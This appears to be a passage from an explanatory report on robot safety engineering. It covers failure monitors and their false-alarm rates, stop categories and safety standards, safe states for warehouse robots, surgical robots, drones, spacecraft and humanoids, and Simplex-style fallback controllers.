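The prediction seems to depend on the proposed movement. When the researchers replaced it with a movement from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The complete monitor averaged 80% both in four sets of simulated tests and on three real tasks (71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates). The researchers had trained ReAP on successes and failures of those same real tasks, so the real-task results don't show how well it would work on a new task.

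### Can a designer rely on the published figures?

Each of the four monitors performed best overall in its own developers' tests, but the rankings change when someone else runs the comparison. Liu and colleagues tested the earlier methods alongside their own. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across tasks and policies, and the time per check, including the 67 ms the policy itself takes.

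| Monitor | Simulated tests | Real tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, from Sentinel | 51–58% | 55–72% | 224 ms |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 53–86% | 63–89% | 77 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | 56–87% | 68–89% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 77–87% | 71–90% | 81 ms |

STAC was little better than guessing in these simulated tests, although its balanced accuracy had exceeded 90% in Agia and colleagues' block-pushing task. The policies and tasks were different, and Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well. A monitor has its own tested range, so a designer has to measure its accuracy with the policy and robot it will be used on.

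None of these monitors is fast enough to prevent a sudden collision. In the factory-arm example, the tool reached the worker's hand 156 ms after the encoder stuck, and the alarm had to come early enough for the arm to brake. Sentinel's alarms in the chair task came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. ReAP's came about 40% of the way through a failed simulated run, with missed failures counted as 100%. These monitors can stop a task that is going wrong, but the robot still needs a simple, fast check of its speed and its distance from people.

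### Why most alarms can be false

How often an alarm is real depends on how often the robot fails, as well as on the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 97% of failures, like Sentinel, and raises false alarms in only 5% of successful runs, which is better than Sentinel managed in most of its tests. If 1 run in 100 fails, 10,000 runs contain 100 failures and 9,900 successes. The monitor raises 97 real alarms and 495 false ones, and misses 3 failures. The share of alarms that are real is

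97 / (97 + 495) ≈ 16%.

The next table shows how this share changes with the failure rate, for the same monitor and the same 10,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,850 | 250 | 150 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 970 | 450 | 30 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 97 | 495 | 3 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | About 500 | Fewer than 1 | 2% |

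Research tests resemble the top rows of the table because researchers need many failures to measure a detection rate. In Sentinel's chair task, half the runs were failures and 10 of the 11 alarms were real. A robot good enough to sell belongs near the bottom, where the people working beside it would find the same monitor far less trustworthy.

Stopping can be right even when an alarm means only a 16% chance that the run is failing. With the costs used earlier in this report, 1,000,000 for an injury and 50 for a harmless stop, the robot should stop if the risk of injury exceeds 1 in 20,000. After an alarm, it should therefore stop if more than about 1 in 3,300 failures would injure someone. The risk from dropping a box in an empty aisle may be below that level, but the risk from a failure beside a packing table where people work probably isn't.

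False alarms also make people more likely to bypass the safeguard. If the warehouse robot made one run every two minutes, day and night, it would stop unnecessarily about 36 times a day. For half its alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. Conformal prediction can guarantee that rate only with at least 99 successful calibration runs, and the higher threshold would miss more failures. A designer can reduce the trade-off by having the robot slow down at a low threshold and start its fallback only at a higher one, if engineers have tested both responses.

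### Construction zones and smoke

The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox both issued recalls in 2026 over conditions that a vehicle can encounter even when all its parts are working. Waymo's recall concerned construction zones, and Zoox's July recall concerned smoke.

The monitors described above could miss both construction zones and smoke. In a construction zone, the cones, barriers and workers may each be familiar from training and only their arrangement new, so the measured distance from the training data could stay low. A driving policy might also follow the wrong lane smoothly through the zone, without the changes of plan that a check like STAC detects. Smoke can thicken gradually, and thin smoke may look much like fog, which the policy may handle well.

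Excluding construction zones or dense smoke from a vehicle's operational design domain protects people only if the vehicle can recognise those conditions in time. By the time of a recall, the vehicles are already on public roads.

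## Which safe state suits which robot?

A robot that detects a dead sensor or a smoke-filled street in time still needs a safe state to enter, and the right one depends on the robot. Cutting power makes many factory arms safe but causes a flying drone to fall.

### Choosing a safe state step by step

A designer can work through four steps for each robot and each job:

1. List the stored energy. A raised load, a moving arm, a compressed spring and a charged battery can all hurt someone after the program has stopped.
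2. Ask who is in danger if the robot freezes, lets go of what it holds, falls over or blocks the way.
3. Choose a state that the robot can reach and hold without the part that has failed.
4. Decide who may restart the robot, and what they must check first.

The first step gives two similar amounts of energy for the warehouse robot. Moving at 1.5 m/s, the 150 kg robot has about 170 J of kinetic energy, and a 10 kg box held 1.5 m above the floor has about 150 J of potential energy. Braking removes the kinetic energy, but the box can still fall on someone's foot an hour later.

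In the second step, the designer finds that freezing is harmless in most aisles but dangerous if the robot is blocking a fire exit. Letting go is dangerous wherever people walk. The answers differ for other machines. A humanoid falls when it loses power, and a robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance.

The third step is to rule out any state that depends on the failed part. If the battery is flat, the motors can't hold the arm up, so the joints need spring-applied brakes and the gripper needs a spring that keeps its jaws closed. The robot also needs a manual brake release so staff can push it away from a fire exit.

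### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. For each one, IEC 61800-5-2 defines a matching function in the drive, the electronics that supply current to a motor.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Drive function | What holds it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Brakes, friction or nothing |
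| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts the power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Brakes, friction or nothing |
| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The motors, under supervision |

Safe torque off only keeps the drive from producing torque. A spinning motor coasts, a raised arm drops unless a brake holds it, and dangerous voltage may remain at the terminals, so an electrician still has to isolate the machine before working on it.

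A category 1 stop is gentler on the gears and can keep the tool on its planned path, but it needs a working drive for a little longer. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* describe such a stop on the company's modular robot, which brakes under control and loses power after 300 ms. A tool that slows steadily from 1 m/s to rest in that time travels 15 cm. If the drive failed to brake, the tool would travel 30 cm before the robot lost power, and a little farther before the mechanical brakes stopped it.

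After a category 2 stop, the drive monitors the motor's position and cuts the torque if the motor moves more than a set amount. The robot can resume quickly, and it can hold a part exactly where it was. But this state depends on the power supply, the drive and the encoder, so a designer can't choose it for a fault in any of them. IEC 60204-1 also requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1.

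### What ISO 10218-1:2025 requires

Factory robots have their own safety standard, ISO 10218. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. Nelson Shea, who is responsible for product safety at Universal Robots, says in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20.

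The standard distinguishes three stops by their purpose. An emergency stop is for someone who sees danger and presses a button. A safeguard, such as a light curtain, triggers a protective stop. The new edition adds a normal stop for situations such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that a normal stop should itself be safe, for instance by not releasing the load, and should give people less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

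Part 2 suggests performance level PL c for the emergency stop and the stricter PL d for the protective stop. The protective stop is probably held to the stricter level because people rely on it many times a day without thinking about it, whereas the emergency stop is a backup that needs somebody to notice the danger and reach the button. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

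When a robot loses power, the main concern is that gravity could move the arm. KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023) describes the final drafts, whose requirements cover dangerous arm movement caused by a power failure and gravity together. Where safety depends on the robot holding its position, a safety function must check that it can, and people must be able to lock or secure the robot while it has no power. The published edition has clauses on position holding, power loss and moving the robot without drive power. It also includes a binding method for measuring stopping time and distance.

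Very weak robots get easier requirements. KANBrief gives the limits for this class as a moving mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s.

Both parts became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume that the robot meets the directive's requirements that they cover. The Machinery Regulation will soon replace the directive.

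Part 1 excludes medical, airborne and space robots, as well as the hazards that arise when an arm rides on a mobile platform. The designers of the warehouse robot could apply Part 1 to the arm but would need another standard for the driving.

### Who may restart the robot?

A robot that has stopped safely can still hurt someone when it restarts, as happened to a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor.

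Designers use a restart interlock to keep the robot stopped after the reason for the stop has gone, until someone resets it. Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. On RobCo's robot, the reset button flashes when all the safety functions are satisfied, and someone then has to press it.

RobCo also offers a stop that resets automatically, for use with suitable devices such as laser scanners. Automatic restart is reasonable if the sensor covers the whole area in which the robot could hurt someone. A light curtain across the entrance to a robot cell doesn't meet that condition, because a worker who has walked through it no longer interrupts the beam, and the robot would start with the worker inside. For the same reason, the reset button belongs where the person pressing it can see the whole cell and nobody inside the cell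 can reach it.

The checks before a restart should match the cause of the stop. After a scanner fault, for example, someone must check that the scanner works as well as that the aisle is clear. If staff can clear every stop with the same button, they will probably press it out of habit.

### Slowing down before stopping

A robot that responds to every problem by cutting its power will stop often and wear out its brakes. Designers can use a graded response instead, in which the robot first slows down, then makes a protective stop, and loses power only if the stop fails or the fault makes controlled braking unreliable.

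Slowing down first makes a robot's stopping distance much shorter. The warehouse robot has a reaction time of 0.2 s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 1.05 m to stop from 1.5 m/s but only 0.18 m from 0.5 m/s. If it slows down when a person is 3 m away, many encounters end without a stop.

Each level has to check that the previous one worked. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s should take the robot about 0.87 s, including reaction time. If it is still moving faster than 0.5 m/s after 1 s, the safety controller can order a protective stop. If the wheels are still turning when they should have stopped, the controller can cut the power and let the spring brakes close.

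Some faults need the last level at once. RobCo's robot makes a category 1 stop when a safety function is triggered, for example by the emergency stop button, but a category 0 stop when the safety system detects an error. RobCo doesn't give a reason, but controlled braking relies on electronics that may be faulty.

The table applies the same approach to the warehouse robot.

| What the monitor detects | Response | Restart |
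|---|---|---|
| A person within 3 m | Slow to 0.5 m/s | Automatic, once the scanner finds the area clear |
| A person within 0.5 m | Protective stop, power kept on | Automatic, after the area has been clear for 2 s |
| No heartbeat from the scanner | Controlled stop, then power off | A technician, after repairing the scanner and testing a stop |
| A 14 kg crate in the gripper | Protective stop, gripper stays closed | A supervisor, after staff remove the crate and the brakes pass a test |
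| A wheel that turns without a command | Power off at once, spring brakes close | A technician, after finding the cause |

Engineers settle these pairs in advance because the robot may not have time to compute a response, and the software that would compute it may depend on the failed part. A fixed list is also easier to test than a program that generates responses while the robot is running.

The list also needs a rule for two faults at once, because the stronger of the two responses can be wrong. For example, if the robot loses its scanner while the gripper's spring is broken, cutting all power would drop the box, so the designer might keep the gripper powered after the wheels have stopped.

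### An arm holding a heavy part

Locked brakes hold an arm in place, but not the part in its gripper. Suppose an arm carries a 20 kg metal panel using suction cups with a total area of 100 cm² and a pressure difference of 0.6 bar. The cups pull with 600 N, about three times the panel's weight of 196 N. If the vacuum pump loses power, a check valve can trap the vacuum, but air still leaks in. If the leak halves the pressure difference every five minutes, the panel falls after about eight.

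At night, it may take more than eight minutes for someone to come. The designer could use spring-closed jaws or have the arm set the panel down on a stand before the arm loses power. Setting the panel down is better while the drives work, because it removes the stored energy. After a drive fault, the arm has to stop where it is, and a fence must keep people from walking underneath.

### An arm pinning a person

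When a robot arm has trapped someone, locked brakes keep it from pressing harder but also keep the person from getting free. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan who was crushed by a robot arm. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know how to turn it off and couldn't help him until someone managed to shut it down.

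A rescuer needs a way to move the arm with the power off. Releasing a brake by hand can press the arm down onto a person trapped underneath. If a 15 kg arm is stretched out horizontally with its centre of mass 0.4 m from the shoulder joint, opening the shoulder brake makes it press down with about 74 N on someone trapped 0.8 m from the joint. A rescuer therefore has to support the arm before opening the brake, and staff have to know this before an accident. ISO 10218-1 requires the instruction handbook to cover emergencies and moving the robot without drive power.

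A robot whose drives and encoders still work could back away by retracing its path. This frees the person faster, but the control system has to locate the person reliably, and an arm that has trapped both a hand and a sleeve could pull on them. Limiting the force from the start is safer. IBF Solutions notes that the limits in Part 2 differ for a body part that is clamped and one that the robot only pushes aside.

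### A surgical robot with an instrument inside a patient

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon at a console moves thin instruments that pass through small cuts in the patient. If the robot's arms went limp after a fault, an instrument could swing into an organ, and if an instrument's jaws opened, a clamped artery could bleed. The robot's first response to a fault is therefore usually to freeze.

A frozen instrument is safe only for a short time. The patient still breathes and may move against the rigid instrument, and any bleeding continues. The staff must be able to open the jaws by hand, withdraw the instrument, move the robot away and finish the operation without it. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robots, supplies a tool for opening the jaws of a stuck instrument. The safe state therefore depends on people as much as on brakes. Someone who can take over has to be at the operating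 table, with conventional instruments ready.

The best-known incident figures for robotic surgery are now old. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. They included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. The rate of reported injuries and deaths was about 83 per 100,000 operations.

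Surgical teams interrupted the operation in 10.4% of the reports. They restarted the robot in 3.1%, switched to surgery without the robot in 7.3% and postponed the operation in 2.5%, with some operations counted more than once. Teams therefore needed the manual fallback hundreds of times. In 8.6% of the reports, instruments moved or worked in ways nobody intended, which freezing the robot is meant to prevent.

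These reports can't establish how often the robot caused the harm. Hospitals and manufacturers don't report some incidents, many reports lack detail, and a patient may die during robotic surgery for reasons unrelated to the machine. The data also predate the robots surgeons mostly use today, so they are poor evidence for current accident rates.

### A drone leaving its permitted airspace

A drone can't stop and wait for long. Hovering takes energy and working motors, and staying in one place also takes a good estimate of position. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may drift while its software holds it level. Landing needs clear ground. Cutting the motors ends the flight with almost any fault, but the drone then falls on whatever is underneath.

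The European rules help operators decide when to use each option. For flights with more than a low risk, operators generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that aviation authorities developed jointly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in 2025. It divides the space around a flight as follows:

- The flight geography is where the operator plans to fly.
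- The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that strays into this volume must return, land or otherwise recover under a prepared procedure.
- The ground risk buffer is the area beyond, where the drone should come down if the operator has lost control of it. The emergency response here can include ending the flight.

Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and a height of 60 m, responds after 1 s and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 20 m to stop, so the contingency volume must be wider than that to leave room for wind and navigation errors. Under SORA's simplest rule, the ground risk buffer must be at least as wide as the flight height, 60 m here. If the motors stop, the drone falls for 3.5 s and travels 35 m forward, ignoring air resistance, which is well inside the buffer.

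A drone descending by parachute at 5 m/s takes 12 s to come down from 60 m, and an 8 m/s wind carries it 96 m in that time. It hits the ground at about 9 m/s, compared with up to about 36 m/s without the parachute, but it lands outside a 60 m buffer, so the operator has to plan for a wider one.

SORA also covers people beyond the ground risk buffer, out to at least 5 km. If the drone could do serious harm there, no single failure may let it leave the buffer. An autopilot that both steers the drone and decides when to end the flight would not meet this requirement, because one error could disable both functions. The operator then needs a separate means of ending the flight, such as a second transmitter and a switch that cuts the motors.

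### A spacecraft in safe mode

An uncrewed spacecraft can drift without endangering anyone, so its safe state protects the mission. In safe mode, it typically switches off its scientific instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits and waits for commands from Earth.

NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flight past Pluto. Compressing data while storing the commands for the flyby had overloaded its main computer. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and restored contact with Earth after about 80 minutes. A message and its reply took about nine hours, so engineers could not have guided it through the fault. They returned it to its planned observations on 7 July.

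A spacecraft in safe mode still needs at least one way to control its attitude, and leaving that mode can be the most dangerous moment. In June 1998, controllers lost contact with SOHO, an ESA and NASA solar observatory, while trying to recover it from an emergency mode that points it at the Sun. According to the agencies' investigation board, the controllers wrongly concluded that a working gyroscope was faulty and switched it off. The software then relied on a gyroscope that was not spinning, so the thrusters made the spacecraft rotate faster and its solar panels turned away from the Sun. Checking whether that gyroscope was spinning would have prevented the loss. Engineers regained contact in August and eventually restored the observatory.

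### When someone withdraws a robot's authorization

A robot may also have to stop even though nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, for example because its operator has revoked permission for the job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that automation teams define approved exit states for this case. He points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and that an action can be safe without being authorized.

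Suppose a supervisor revokes the warehouse robot's permission while its arm is passing a 10 kg box over a packing table. Freezing would leave the box hanging over the table. A better exit might be to put the box down, fold the arm and stop, provided this takes no more than a few seconds. If the supervisor revoked permission because an intruder has taken control of the software, a separate controller must carry out a different exit.

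Existing rules may define some exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML and ISA-88, two industrial standards that describe machine states and batch processes, but advises teams to check what each one covers. He also wants a record of who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator, the part that produces movement.

Two recent robot designs handle that delay differently. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a control system for robot navigation, gives each permission a version number. If someone pauses a robot that has permission 7, the number goes up, and the system rejects any waypoint still marked with a 7. The system can also stop the robot for an obstacle or a timeout without waiting for the planning software. The robot can move again only after the stop is explicitly cleared and the system updates its information about the surroundings and issues a new permission.

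*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a design for fleets of robots that request work from one another, applies a revocation only at the next request, so an action already under way continues. A robot on a 40-second drive across a warehouse may keep moving for up to 40 seconds after losing its authorization. This avoids half-finished movements, but the design needs a separate emergency stop. NavGPT-3 instead stops the robot immediately, which is a poor choice when the robot is holding a box in the air.

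Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing can miss short but delicate moments. If closing the gripper takes 0.5 s of a 60-second job, there is an 8% chance that 300 random withdrawals will all miss it, so engineers should also aim some tests at such moments.

### Safe states compared

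| Robot | Safe state | What the state needs in order to hold | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Standing still, brakes closed, box held or set down | Spring brakes, a gripper that stays closed without power, enough grip on the floor | It blocks an exit, or slides on a wet floor |
| Arm holding a heavy part | Part on a stand, or arm locked with the part held | Working drives to set the part down, otherwise brakes and a gripper that hold without power | The part falls as the vacuum leaks away |
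| Arm pinning a person | Force removed and the person free | A brake release and a rescuer who supports the arm, or working drives to back away | The arm sinks onto the person, or pulls on trapped clothing |
| Surgical robot | Instruments frozen, then withdrawn by hand | Brakes, a manual release for the jaws, a team ready to take over | Bleeding, or injury if the patient moves |
| Drone | On the ground inside the permitted area or its buffer | Power and a position estimate for a controlled landing, or an independent means of ending the flight | It lands on someone, or drifts under its parachute |
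| Spacecraft | Panels towards the Sun, instruments off, radio listening | Attitude control, power and a working receiver | Controllers make an error during recovery |

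## How can a designer show that the fallback will work?

A safe state protects people only if the robot can still reach it when something goes wrong. If the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and first detects a person 1 m ahead, it can't brake in time, because it needs 1.05 m to stop. The robot must start its fallback while it can still reach the safe state, so a designer has to find the states from which the fallback succeeds and make sure the robot stays within them.

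### How far the warehouse robot travels before it stops

The stopping distance is

s = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

Suppose the robot starts to brake when its scanner detects something within 1.3 m. On a dry floor at 1.5 m/s, it travels 0.30 m during its reaction time and 0.75 m while braking, so it stops 0.25 m short of the obstacle. If water on the floor reduces the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 2.55 m to stop. It would still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when it hit a person standing 1.3 m away.

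To stop within 1.3 m on the wet floor, the robot can drive no faster than about 1.04 m/s, the speed at which 0.2v + v² = 1.3. The table also includes a 3° ramp, where gravity cancels about a third of the braking.

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor | Down a dry 3° ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.35 m | 0.23 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.53 m | 1.20 m | 0.71 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.05 m | 2.55 m | 1.44 m |

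At full speed, a 1.3 m zone is too short even on the dry ramp. On a wet 3° ramp the robot doesn't stop, because gravity pulls it downhill slightly harder than the wheels can hold it back.

The designer could limit the robot to 1.04 m/s everywhere, but a 60 m trip would then take 58 seconds instead of 40. The designer could instead use the graded response from the previous section, which starts when a person is 3 m away. On the wet floor, the robot would still be moving at 1.1 m/s when its speed is checked after 1 s, so it would make a protective stop and come to rest 45 cm from the person.

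These distances are for a person who is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in the 1.2 s the robot needs to stop on a dry floor, so the zone would have to be about 3 m long even on that surface.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex design, a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one before the machine reaches a state the simple controller can't handle. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way to replace control software in a running factory, even if the new version has errors. Running the same program on several computers doesn't protect against errors in the program, as the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 showed in 1996.

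For a robot, the architecture works as follows:

1. A capable controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action. Engineers don't have to verify this controller.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the robot safe from that state, the decision module allows the action.
4. Otherwise the decision module gives control to the simple controller. Engineers have to verify both of these parts.

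The decision module doesn't need to judge whether the proposed action is good. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but verified. A short check shows whether the fast program has put the list in order. If it hasn't, or if it takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. A steering command often can't be checked for correctness in this way, but a decision module can check whether the robot would still be recoverable after carrying it out.

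Sha set out this principle in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### When should the simple controller take over?

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the machine within those limits from then on. Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a shelf 0.8 m away and can't stop in that distance. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because the robot will hit the shelf even if the simple controller brakes immediately.

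The decision module also needs a margin, because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s while the robot is driving toward an obstacle at 1.2 m/s on a dry floor. The robot could stop within 0.72 m if it started its fallback now. But if the capable controller accelerates at 1 m/s² until the next check, the robot moves 0.125 m closer and reaches 1.3 m/s, and then needs another 0.82 m to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over if the obstacle is less than about 0.95 m away.

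For a machine that has to balance, engineers often describe the recoverable states with an ellipsoid. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the condition

xᵀPx < 1,

where x lists the quantities that describe the state and P is a table of numbers that depends on the simple controller. As an invented example, consider a pole balancing on a cart with the condition

(lean / 10°)² + (turning speed / 40° per second)² < 1.

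A pole that leans 6° and turns at 20° per second gives 0.61, so it is recoverable. One that leans 8° and turns at 30° per second gives 1.20, so the simple controller must take over earlier, even though each value is within its own limit. A real condition would usually include another term to distinguish a pole that is falling from one that is swinging back upright.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with such a pole. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any errors they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control of the pole but not make it worse.

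*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the ways of deriving a switching rule into three categories. Engineers can work out an algebraic condition in advance, as in the stopping-distance example, or store an approximation of the recoverable set, such as an ellipsoid. Alternatively, the computer can check during operation whether a particular sequence of commands is safe, which takes more computing time but can avoid unnecessary switches. If that check takes too long, some designs use a previously stored safe sequence. With any of these methods, the rule can be only as good as the description of the recoverable set.

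Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

### The fallback has an envelope too

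A verified fallback can fail if the machine or its surroundings differ from what the engineers assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software errors well but may not work after a physical failure, because the failure can change how the machine moves. For the warehouse robot, a worn brake has the same effect as a wet floor. If the decision module still uses a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², it will let the robot drive too fast and will switch to the brakes too late.

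Because the fallback can't rely on the part that has failed, designers have to repeat the analysis for each fault they want to cover, using only the parts that still work. They also have to isolate the two controllers from each other. If the capable controller can overwrite the simple controller's memory or use up all the processor's time, an error in the capable controller can disable the simple one.

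Engineers disagree about whether they need to verify the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification work into the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the fallback's safety. The second approach can work if the computer checks each planned fallback before relying on it, but the designer then has to verify the checker and the model it uses. The paper gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

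A fallback also has to finish in time. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods for designing backup controllers because these methods set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course. For example, a controller that eventually stops a swinging load is of little use if the load will reach a worker in half a second.

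The designer still has to test the assumptions behind the mathematical analysis, such as the deceleration on each kind of floor. The rule of three gives the number of test stops needed, and most of them should start near the edge of the recoverable set. A thousand successful stops from 0.3 m/s provide little evidence about a stop from 1.5 m/s with a full load.

### Keeping an escape route open

Some robots can't just brake, because they have to move to reach a safe state. A delivery drone that loses its vision over a busy road, for example, has to fly clear of the road before it can land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that keeps a route to a safe state available throughout the flight.

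In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In the fallback-safe version, the controller makes two plans each time, a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that leads to a recovery set. A recovery set is a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without the sensor or network that has failed. For a drone, it could be all the states in which the drone has landed on suitable ground.

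Both plans must begin with the same action, so the robot can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if an alarm sounds after that action. The fallback plan must also work for every disturbance and estimation error within limits the designer has chosen, and it can use only measurements that remain reliable after the fault. If a drone's camera software fails, for example, the plan may use the measured speed and tilt but not the position the software estimated from images.

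In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone until it found a path along which the drone could always reach safe ground on one side or the other. Another controller flew normally and looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision failed, and the drone crash-landed in the strip.

The guarantee holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first estimation error outside the chosen limits. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrated their monitor on runs in which the vision failed, whereas the monitors in the earlier section used successful runs. This bounds the rate of missed detections instead of false alarms. A bound of 5% requires at least 20 runs with vision failures, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 1,000. The bound also becomes weaker if the new conditions differ from those in the calibration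 runs.

One study tested a complete system, including a monitor and a fallback, on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The system's network had been trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the test runs added conditions such as rain and snow. The fallback was to brake. After 100 calibration runs, the monitor met the chosen limit on missed detections across 900 test runs, with almost no false alarms even when the limit was as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would have failed if it had continued.

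All these tests took place in simulation, and the drone tests assumed a monitor that made no mistakes. The method also doesn't allow the robot to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### FORTRESS: choosing a fallback in unfamiliar surroundings

The designer of a delivery drone can't list every safe landing place in a city. One option is to have AI models look for them during the flight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes two such systems. AESOP uses a language model to select the best fallback from those available, while FORTRESS generates new ones.

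*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that runs large models while conditions are still normal because they are too slow to use in an emergency. Engineers supply general descriptions of fallbacks, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model finds matching places in the camera image, which takes about 5.8 seconds on a drone, and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby, which takes between 4 and 16 seconds depending on the model.

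When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot plans a path to one of the stored places, avoiding dangerous areas as well as obstacles. To identify the dangerous areas, a smaller network turns a description of each area into a list of numbers and uses it to measure how similar the area is to each listed danger. The robot can then treat a ladder alone as harmless but a person on a ladder as a danger, even if neither had appeared in an earlier accident.

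The check for danger takes 0.011 seconds, but planning the path takes 1.28 seconds on average. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels about 13 m during planning, so it still needs a simpler response to a sudden obstacle.

Ganai and colleagues also tested the danger check with data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The best network identified 82% of the dangerous descriptions and correctly cleared 98% of the safe ones. Two other networks identified only 59% and 51% of the dangerous ones, so the choice of network matters a great deal.

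FORTRESS doesn't ensure during normal flight that a safe landing place remains within reach. If there is no safe path to the first place, the planner tries another, but it may not find one it can reach safely. Its avoidance areas are also fixed in size, and the planner doesn't account for changing wind or floor grip. FORTRESS could provide good destinations for a fallback, but a designer would need something like fallback-safe MPC to keep one of them reachable.

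### Why cutting the power is dangerous for a humanoid

A humanoid falls if an emergency stop cuts the power to its motors. If a robot 1.3 m tall topples stiffly, like a uniform pole, its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s, and it can strike anyone standing within 1.3 m.

Whether a humanoid can stop on the spot depends on its posture and speed. A standard simplified model treats the robot as a weight on a massless leg. If the weight is at height h and moves forward at speed v, the foot must cover a point at a distance of

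x + v√(h/g)

in front of the ankle, where x is how far the weight is already in front of it and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a weight 0.7 m high and directly above the ankle, that distance is 8 cm at 0.3 m/s and 16 cm at 0.6 m/s. If the foot reaches 12 cm in front of the ankle, the robot can stop without another step in the first case but not in the second. A fallback that simply freezes the legs would make it fall.

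Some makers use a controlled collapse, in which the motors resist joint movement so the robot sinks instead of dropping. Unitree's humanoids have a damping mode of this kind. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg robot sinks by 0.5 m, the motors have to absorb about 170 J. Electric motors can provide some resistance without a battery, because a turning motor works as a generator and slows down if its terminals are connected together. A collapsing robot can still drop its load or land on someone's foot, so the designer has to keep people out of the area around it.

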